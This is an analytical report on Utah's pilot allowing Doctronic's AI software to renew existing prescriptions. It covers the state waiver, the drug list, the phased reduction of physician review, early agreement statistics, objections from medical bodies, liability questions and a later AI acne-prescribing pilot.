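Utah is testing whether software can renew routine prescriptions without a physician's countersignature. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily waive a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces it agrees. In October 2025 the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed a waiver agreement with Doctronic, a New York startup whose free chatbot answers health questions. The pilot began in December 2025 and the state announced it on January 6, 2026, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026).

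Doctronic's software may grant 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. The state hopes that faster renewals will keep patients from running out of medicine. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) estimates that renewals make up about 80% of all medication activity. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year.

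### What the state waived

The contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title. In it, the licensing division promises not to treat the software's renewals as unlicensed practice. Patients keep their right to sue, and federal law still applies.

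Under a less conspicuous clause of the contract, the division will not enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a Doctronic clinician who relies on the software, acts only as the named prescriber, and has no direct contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which says that a licensed physician's name is on every renewal and that the licensing standards for those professionals are "untouched". The FAQ lists changes to the contract since it was signed, but none to this clause.

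The clause matters little while a physician reviews each renewal, but it would matter much more once the software acted alone under a physician's name. The state would have agreed in advance not to discipline that physician for relying on the software, although a patient could still sue.

### From request to renewal

The contract sets out the following steps:

1. The software discloses that it is AI and explains how to complain to the state. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside service.
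2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks the name, drug and dose.
3. The software looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network with records of the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a physician.
4. The software asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
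5. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software recommends renewal. If they don't, or if they conflict or suggest a complication, it hands the case to a physician licensed in Utah.

If the dizzy patient asked for a renewal, the fourth step should reveal the dizziness and the fifth should send the case to a physician. A patient can also ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

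If the software can't read the label or match the name, it tells the patient that it can't help and gives an email address for technical support. This route ends without a handover to a clinician, even though the patient may have only a few tablets left.

### Which drugs are on the list

The original list had 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum. It ranged from vitamin C and melatonin to antidepressants and blood thinners. The contract bars controlled substances, and Axios reports that injectables and ADHD drugs are excluded too. The state has since removed flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets.

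The list includes drugs for which a recent lab test matters, and a patient's answers in a chat can't replace that test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) states that the list also leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes that Doctronic have current blood test results on file for patients who take blood thinners or chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug.

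### Three phases, and the one in force

The plan is a form of staged autonomy, in which review shrinks as evidence accumulates.

| Phase | What a physician reviews | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal, before the pharmacy gets it | Until 250 prescriptions have been filled in a drug group and the state approves the move |
| Two | Every renewal, after the pharmacy gets it | The next 1,000 patients |
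| Three | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | The rest of the pilot |

The contract originally ended phase one after 250 patients in total. Requiring 250 prescriptions for each drug group is much stricter. The contract sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, and if the groups match these classes, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group has left phase one. But a group can still mix mild drugs with risky ones. Aspirin is in the same class as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, so 250 prescriptions mostly for aspirin could count as evidence for all three.

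Even 250 renewals without a mistake would show only that the error rate is probably below 1.2%. The contract lists benchmarks to measure in phase one, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no minimum figure for any of them.

Sampling in phase three would detect frequent errors but could easily miss rare ones. Suppose the software renews 2,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are unsafe. A 5% sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of the ten. If it contains one, the patient may have been taking the tablets for weeks by the time it is reviewed.

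Phase one still appears to be in force. In April the state said that a physician was approving every renewal. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), published by the Associated Press in July, reported that this was still so and that the company expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon. The office's FAQ, which also covers pilots announced in October, says that phase two needs the office's approval, that Doctronic's first term ends in October 2026, and that continuing would require a new decision. It records neither the approval nor a new decision.

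### The first results

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports five months of results. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They thought 69% of the cases sent to them were appropriate to send and 31% were overcautious.

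Those percentages translate into the following numbers for every 1,000 requests:

| Software's choice | Physician agreed | Physician did not |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| Hand over (280) | 193 | 87 were overcautious |

If the software had acted alone, about 65 of the 1,000 patients would have received a renewal that a physician was not yet ready to approve. Not all of these renewals would have been dangerous, because the missing laboratory result would often have been normal. The 87 overcautious handovers took up physicians' time and made patients wait. The office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

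The software and the physicians agreed on 848 of the 1,000 requests, or 85%. That is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always recommended renewal would have agreed with the physicians on 742, or 74%. This assumes that the physicians would have renewed the 87 requests on which the software was overcautious.

About three months after the pilot launched, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the state of any serious incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as posing no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about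 features such as round-the-clock access and help in several languages.

Doctronic also advertises a much higher figure, saying that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). According to the contract, this figure comes from a study, co-written by both of the company's founders, of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The treatment plans matched in 99.2% of those visits and the leading diagnosis in 81%. The 99% is poor evidence about renewals, because treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug for another 90 days.

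### Why agreement is weak evidence

In phase one, the physician reviews a recommendation the software has already made. Automation bias does the most harm in this arrangement. The same rate of agreement between physician and software can arise in very different situations. The table shows two made-up examples, each with 1,000 recommended renewals.

| | Few errors, alert physicians | Many errors, trusting physicians |
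|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Unsafe ones that physicians question | 18 | 40 |
| Safe ones that physicians question | 72 | 50 |
| Agreement | 91% | 91% |
| Unsafe ones that reach a pharmacy | 2 | 60 |

The 91% in Utah's results fits both columns. The state could tell them apart by planting errors or by having physicians decide first.

A second weakness would remain even if the physician were perfectly alert, because physicians judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered, according to TechTarget. If a patient's kidney function has worsened without the patient knowing, the software and the physician will both approve the renewal, and the case will count as agreement. The agreement statistics can't measure how often this happens, because nobody in the process has the missing fact.

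The office states in its own memo that nobody knows how patients who choose Doctronic differ from other patients. If Doctronic's users are younger and healthier, the results may look better than they would in a typical clinic.

### The medical board and the state

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the licensing division, asked for the program's immediate suspension. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It described renewals as "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners", because each one is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without this review, the board warned, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

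The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that a physician was approving every renewal in phase one, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". It adds that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the plan included many of their suggestions. It also criticizes the board for writing its letter outside a public meeting.

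The reply is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it does much less to answer the board's broader objection to renewals that no physician has assessed, which would begin in phase two. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) noted that the state did not say what the medical reviewers had concluded overall. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told the station he feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths". In July, Perrone reported that five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, were overseeing the program. The board has since set up a working group on AI, which meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals.

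In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they are safe, effective and equitable. The college argued that agreement rates alone do not establish safety. It wants evaluators to check whether the software misses significant problems, wrongly approves or denies renewals, or performs worse for underserved patients.

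The college also warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer to software's recommendations. That bias weakens the college's case for keeping a physician's approval on every renewal, but not its request for independent evidence.

### The dispute over medical records

Critics want Doctronic to see a patient's full medical record before it renews a prescription. In its May 2026 memo, the office takes this criticism seriously and distinguishes a medical record, "a clinical narrative", from the Surescripts data, "a fill record". A full record might show a failing kidney, a recent pregnancy, or a bipolar diagnosis in someone taking an antidepressant, which patients may not mention themselves. A hospital may also have stopped a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy data.

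The office considered three options:

- Doctronic could renew a prescription only after it had retrieved the patient's record or the patient had accepted a free telehealth appointment.
- Doctronic would have to recommend one or the other on the first or second visit, but patients could decline both and give a reason.
- Nothing would change.

It recommended the second. A strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The memo also compares Doctronic with ordinary practice. Covering clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, telehealth companies renew prescriptions for people they have never treated, and Utah's pharmacists may give an emergency refill based on their own dispensing records.

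These comparisons show that existing care is often poorly informed, but they don't show that it is safe. The memo acknowledges that pharmacists talk to patients face to face, and that records matter most in long-term disease, which is what the pilot covers. Its recommendation also relies on phase one's physician review, which the plan is designed to remove. A patient who declines both offers can still get a renewal, even though Doctronic may have the least information about that patient.

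The memo sets stricter rules for certain drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner, the software would have to ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke-like emergency, interacting drugs and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at around day 90. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would need a visit by day 60 and every three months after that.

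### Who would pay for a mistake

The memo also found that Doctronic's public terms of service said the company could not be "held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals made under the pilot. The office's FAQ now says that companies may not broadly disclaim liability and must either have insurance that covers AI or be able to pay claims themselves.

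Insurance helps an injured patient only if someone is liable. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford University, said courts have not settled whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because no one has brought the question to court (Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026)). In phase three, a renewal would involve the company that built the software, a physician whose name was used, the pharmacist who filled the order and the state that waived the rule, and each could blame another. The contract already requires Doctronic to protect the state agencies from claims arising from the pilot.

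### First prescriptions and outside evaluators

On October 5, 2026, Utah announced a pilot that goes beyond renewals. Software from Nolla Health diagnoses mild or moderate acne in adults and issues a first prescription. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

The software works from photographs of the face and structured questions. It can choose only from topical treatments approved in advance, and it must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. These limits resemble the list of permitted actions an engineer would use to enforce a fixed boundary, except that this list includes a reserved decision.

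ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software prescribes alone and a physician reviews the cases daily. After that, a physician checks a sample each week. The state's FAQ instead describes two independent physicians approving each prescription in the first stage, weekly reviews in the second, and monthly audits of at least 10% in the third.

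The FAQ also sets a pass mark for leaving the first stage, which Doctronic's contract does not. The software must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and must stop whenever a rule requires it to. Nolla claims more than 96% agreement in earlier real cases. Doctronic's 91% would be below the pass mark if physicians' requests for more information count as disagreement.

Utah has several other pilots in health care:

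- Legion Health and August AI have agreements to renew existing prescriptions, though August AI had not started by October 8.
- Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans for women. It had not started by then either.
- A dental project tests whether hygienists with an AI tool can make certain diagnoses without a dentist, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

The expansion brought in outside evaluators. According to the FAQ, auditing firms and academic health organizations will inspect records of the software's decisions and try to break its safeguards, and evaluators approved by the office will vet new proposals. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's effort. The outside evaluation partly meets the American College of Physicians'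 demand for independent evidence. How fully it does depends on whether the evaluators look only at the software's records or also find out what happened to the patients.

### Federal law

A state can waive its own rules but not federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises questions about whether the software is a medical device, whether it needs FDA review, and whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe at all. The same questions apply to Doctronic. Its software deals directly with patients, so it would probably not qualify for the FDA's exclusion for clinical decision support.

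The FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That lets the pilot continue, but it isn't a finding that the software is safe or lawful, and the agency could still intervene later.

### What each side can claim

Supporters of a fixed boundary can point to the 9% of recommended renewals for which physicians wanted more information. They can also cite the clause that protects named prescribers as proof that a prescription can carry a physician's name even if no physician considered the case. The FAQ says that a physician approves each renewal "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the software. Approval through the protocol resembles a standing order, except that software applies it instead of a nurse. But the pilot provides no evidence of serious harm.

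The state's revisions are encouraging for those who would route decisions by risk. Utah removed a heart-rhythm drug from the pilot, proposed laboratory tests and visits for blood thinners, and changed nothing for vitamins. The FAQ states the same principle, that the state is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm and be harder to undo. But the revisions lack a measured error rate for each drug, and the software's agreement with physicians doesn't measure that.

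So far, the pilot has given people who want software to decide alone little more than a legal precedent. As long as a physician approves every renewal, the pilot can't show how patients fare without that approval. The office also plans to measure most of the benefits in later phases, after it has further established safety. But even while physicians approve the renewals, the state could collect some of that evidence by comparing how often Doctronic's patients and similar patients elsewhere run out of their tablets.
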